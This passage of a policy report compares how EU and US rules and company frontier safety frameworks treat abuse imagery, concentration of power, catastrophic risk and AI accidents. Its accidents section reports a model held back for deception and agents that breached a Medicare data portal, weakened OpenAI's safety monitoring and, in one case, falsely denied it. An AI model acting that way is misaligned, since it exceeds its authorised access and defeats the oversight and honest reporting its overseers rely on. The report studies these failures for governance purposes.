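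These measures would do more to prevent coups and abuses by governments than to prevent people from gradually losing influence, which could happen even if every company was open and every model obeyed the law. Laws could require people to keep making certain decisions in courts, armies and government offices, but countries that did this might fall behind those that automated faster. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to slow this loss of influence, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

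## How catastrophic and accident risks are handled, and why the treatment differs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test their leading models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Each has published a frontier safety framework that describes the tests and what the company will do if a model fails them. These frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. Abuse imagery and concentration of power mostly fall under other company policies and laws, which often apply later and use different tests.

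### From test results to a release decision

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* follow the same basic procedure for every systemic risk they identify. Under Commitment 3, they collect information about the risk, test the model, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. They also monitor the model after release.

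Commitment 4 requires developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They usually do this with tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be a level the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model in the lowest tier is little more useful than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. In the second, it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. In the third, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work on a biological threat itself once connected to the right equipment.

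Suppose tests place a new model just below the second tier. The Code requires a safety margin because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, so the company might treat it as if it had reached that tier. The company must then show that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If it can't, it must add safeguards, restrict or delay the release, or withdraw the model if it is already available, and then repeat the assessment.

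Under Commitment 5, the safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including by retraining the model. They must also suit how the company releases the model, so an output filter alone is not enough for an open-weight model.

Measure 4.1 requires tiers for the four specified systemic risks. For any other systemic risk, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it must still find the risk acceptable before release. Tiers could work for abuse imagery. A company could test whether a model can generate a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did with images of a child wearing glasses. It might set one tier at the point where an ordinary user succeeds within 100 attempts, and a higher tier at the point where the first attempt usually succeeds. For concentration of power, it could instead limit how far its internal models may get ahead of the ones it releases.

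The procedure leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, in which case its release would add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard. Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

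### What the published frameworks cover

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from established risk management. The frameworks focused on categories of risk chosen in advance and did almost nothing to look for others. A company that works this way is unlikely to add abuse imagery or concentration of power to its list on its own.

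OpenAI's categories are the same as the Code's four specified risks. The company uses one framework to comply with both European and Californian law. It defines systemic risk in terms of "severe harm", such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The AI Act has no such threshold and explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights, so OpenAI's definition seems to direct attention away from harms like abuse imagery.

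Google's framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from misaligned models and automated AI research. It leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices. It warns that someone who stole a model able to automate AI research could quickly build far more powerful ones. Google would gain the same ability from its own model, but the framework does not treat that as a risk.

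Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to naming concentration of power. It sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, partly because this could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A model reaches the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that all companies at this point restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with their models, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation alone. The policy leaves harms that are not catastrophic to Anthropic's rules for users and its research on society. Anthropic has since updated the policy, most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026.

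None of these three documents identifies either harm as a systemic risk of the company's models, but a provider may have reported one of them as such to the AI Office without making this public. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they looked for risks beyond the specified four, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A company can also consider a harm without treating it as systemic. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, includes concentration of power among the risks to review but then focuses on four key systemic risks.

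Signing the Code does not guarantee good safety practices either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta, which refused to sign, rose to fourth. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, fell to seventh, and Mistral, another signatory, came last.

### Definitions in California and New York

American laws on frontier models define the risks more narrowly than the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

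- give expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The law's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

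New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by criminal conduct of an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) notes many similarities between the two laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

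Abuse imagery almost never fits these definitions. A thousand fake nudes are usually separate incidents, and a person asked for each one. An unsupervised AI agent that extorted children might qualify, but only if its campaign seriously injured more than 50 of them and a court treated the campaign as a single incident.

Even a violent seizure of power might not meet the definitions of catastrophic risk. If a president ordered drones to kill thousands of protesters, the drones would not have escaped their user's control, and he could argue that he supervised them. The definitions mainly cover AI that helps with terrible weapons or acts without human control, not the political worry that a few people will be firmly in charge.

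### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's November 2026 proposal would go further than either state law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic had already proposed legislation in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks it covered: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Abuse imagery and concentration of power are not among them. But Anthropic wanted federal law to override state law only on the functions that the federal law specifically regulated, such as tests for catastrophic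 risk, so state laws against abuse imagery would remain in force.

Amodei's waiting period could also limit economic power, because it would slow the feedback loop between one model and the next. The power to block training is riskier because, while it would restrain companies, it could also help a government that itself wanted to control the strongest AI, unless courts or legislators could review its decisions.

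### Accidents and incident reports

Companies sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

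Other failures appear only when people use a model. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Information Age, one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Later in October, ABC News reported two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of these two agents then falsely denied doing so.

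The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
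| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

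California also allows 15 days, according to the law firm Freshfields, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Its list of critical safety incidents is much narrower and would not normally cover abuse imagery. The list includes injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the EU Code, abuse imagery could well trigger a report. If a girl needs psychiatric treatment after her classmates share a fake nude of her, she has suffered serious harm to her mental health, so the 15-day deadline would probably apply. If she kills herself, the deadline is ten days. The picture alone is less certain to be enough, because the Code refers to obligations under EU law, and a classmate who makes a fake nude at home may have broken only national law. But a provider whose weak safeguards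 break the new Article 5 ban has broken EU law, so the ban should make more of these cases reportable.

A provider must report a serious incident even if it has not identified abuse imagery as a systemic risk, and it must take that incident into account when it next looks for systemic risks. A series of such reports would make it much harder to exclude abuse imagery from those risks.

But many cases will never be reported. The Code's deadlines apply only to models in the systemic-risk class, which excludes most specialised image generators. Providers must check police reports, the news and social media for incidents, but people can rarely tell from a picture which model made it. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out that its model was used.

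Gradual concentration of power may produce no incident at all, because there may be no date on which a serious harm occurred.

### The four risks compared

The table simplifies a good deal because some harms belong in more than one row. Loss of control, for example, can be both an accident and a catastrophe.

| Risk | Who must act | When | On what test | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery | Providers of AI systems, online platforms, police and prosecutors | When a company offers a tool, and after someone makes or shares an image | Whether safeguards are adequate, or whether an image is illegal or non-consensual | Fines, removal of images, withdrawal of tools, prosecution |
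| Concentration of power | Mostly competition authorities, courts and legislatures | When companies merge or abuse their position, or officials exceed their powers | Harm to competition, or a breach of constitutional or other law | Blocked mergers, orders to share access, court rulings |
| Catastrophe | Developers of the most capable models | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Capability tiers, and the estimated probability and severity of harm | Safeguards, restricted or delayed release, withdrawal |
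| Accident | Developers of the most capable models | Before release, and within 2 to 15 days of learning of a serious incident | Tests of the model's behaviour, then the harm that occurred | Correction, incident reports, withdrawal |

Of the risks in the table, the rules for catastrophic risks place the most responsibility on developers before anyone has been hurt. For abuse imagery, the Article 5 ban now gives developers some responsibility at that stage too, but it doesn't require them to publish tests or explain to a regulator why they are releasing a model.

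### Why the treatment differs

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI selects a capability only if its dangers meet all five of its conditions by being plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These conditions cover dependence on frontier capabilities, severity and measurability, which are three common explanations for the difference in treatment. Existing law and company interest may also matter.

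The explanation closest to the wording of the AI Act is that catastrophic risks depend on frontier capabilities. A novice may need a very good model to make a biological weapon, whereas people were making fake nudes with simple apps in 2019. But companies do not use the same baseline for both. Google compares the help a model gives with weapons and cyberattacks to what people could do without generative AI, and OpenAI's second CBRN tier uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Realistic AI videos of children being abused would look very new by either standard, and less new only in comparison with other recent models. Google does consider those models too, but only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The explanation also fits concentration of power poorly, because that risk depends heavily on what the best models can do.

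Severity is a better reason for treating abuse imagery differently from catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even a small chance of such an event can justify a lot of precaution. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people averages 1,000 deaths a year. Society can also improve its safeguards after someone makes a fake nude, but it may not have that opportunity after a pandemic.

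Thresholds based on a single incident leave out harms that add up across many incidents. California's definition would exclude the harm to the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's estimate of deepfake victims. Severity also cannot explain why the frameworks omit concentration of power, since lasting authoritarian rule could be as bad as many of the catastrophes they cover. A company could still reasonably say that the probability of such rule is too uncertain.

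How easily a risk can be measured explains less of the difference in treatment than it might seem. The law makes it hard to test a model for CSAM directly, but testers can use harmless substitutes, and hotlines and surveys provide some evidence of actual harm. By contrast, OpenAI has not yet set any tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, as Google does its threshold for manipulation. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission and the Code's signatories were still working on manipulation at the third meeting of their taskforce. Regulators were evidently willing to include some risks before anyone knew how to measure them well.

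Concentration of power is harder still, because no test of a model can show how its owner will behave. But a company can measure some of the conditions that make such concentration more likely, such as how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one attempt to do this.

Existing law probably explains more about how abuse imagery is treated. Police, hotlines and platforms were already dealing with it when the Code was written, and lawmakers have since added bans and removal duties. But biological attacks and hacking were also crimes long before AI, and governments still want developers to test their models for these risks. Criminal law works badly when the offender is hard to find or the damage is irreversible, and both problems can arise with abuse imagery. For concentration of power, competition law covers part of the economic problem, but constitutional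 law may fail if a government becomes strong enough to ignore the courts.

Company self-interest is the hardest explanation to test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits the view that companies shape which risks count, but lawmakers may also have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Companies have an obvious reason not to classify concentration of power as a danger, since it could result from their own success. They have less reason to neglect abuse imagery, which damages their reputation and can lead to prosecution, although stronger safeguards cost money and may drive away some users. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also run expensive tests for weapons risks, and Anthropic has published a recommendation to restrict its own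 chief executive.

Existing law and a focus on single, very large events probably best explain why abuse imagery is treated differently. For concentration of power, company interest and the difficulty of judging a model's owner by testing the model seem more important.

### Should the treatment be equal?

Equal treatment could mean requiring every developer in the systemic-risk class to test for abuse imagery and concentration of power before release, and to explain its decision to the AI Office. The different risks need not receive equal resources.

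The case for this is strongest for abuse imagery. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it needs testing before release for CSAM as much as for weapons. The Article 5 ban applies to AI systems and makes an exception for misuse that needs significant technical modification. The Code would also fill this gap, because it applies to models and expects safeguards to withstand retraining. A developer of a powerful open-weight video model would have to find out what offenders could do with it after a few days' work.

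One argument against equal treatment is that it could weaken the response to both kinds of harm. Few people can test models for catastrophic risks, and a longer list would leave them less time for biological weapons. The benefits would also be limited, because most of the image generators that offenders use are too small for the Code to cover. Under the Code's procedure, companies also judge whether a risk is acceptable, which is an odd judgment to make about CSAM. A risk assessment might let a company argue that a certain amount of the material is tolerable, whereas a ban forbids all of it.

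These objections do not rule out a pre-release test, as long as the ban stays in place. Different specialists would do most of the work, because virus experts can contribute little to assessing an image generator. A narrow description of what to test for, such as realistic sexual video of identifiable people or children, would also keep the extra work manageable.

Equal treatment would do less to limit concentration of power, since companies are poor judges of their own dominance. Companies would help more by giving outsiders specific facts, such as how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and leaving legislators, courts and competition authorities to judge what those facts mean.

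There is little evidence on which measures work, but one survey suggests that some would suit very different risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and similar threats, and discrimination. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it properly, and a competent regulator supervised them.

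Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% of respondents agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For risk assessments before release, 70 to 86% agreed, and for outside audits, 62 to 87%. Majorities therefore considered the same three measures effective for both weapons and discrimination. This is evidence against the idea that harms to fundamental rights need an entirely separate approach. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

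The survey measured opinions rather than results, and it did not ask about abuse imagery or concentration of power. Only a quarter of the experts Uuk and colleagues contacted took part, and just six of the 76 participants worked in industry, so the answers may understate the practical difficulties. The survey also assumed a competent regulator, which leaves out one of the main problems with enforcing any of these rules. Some experts warned that audits alone may not be enough for complex, long-term risks, and the gradual concentration of power is such a risk.
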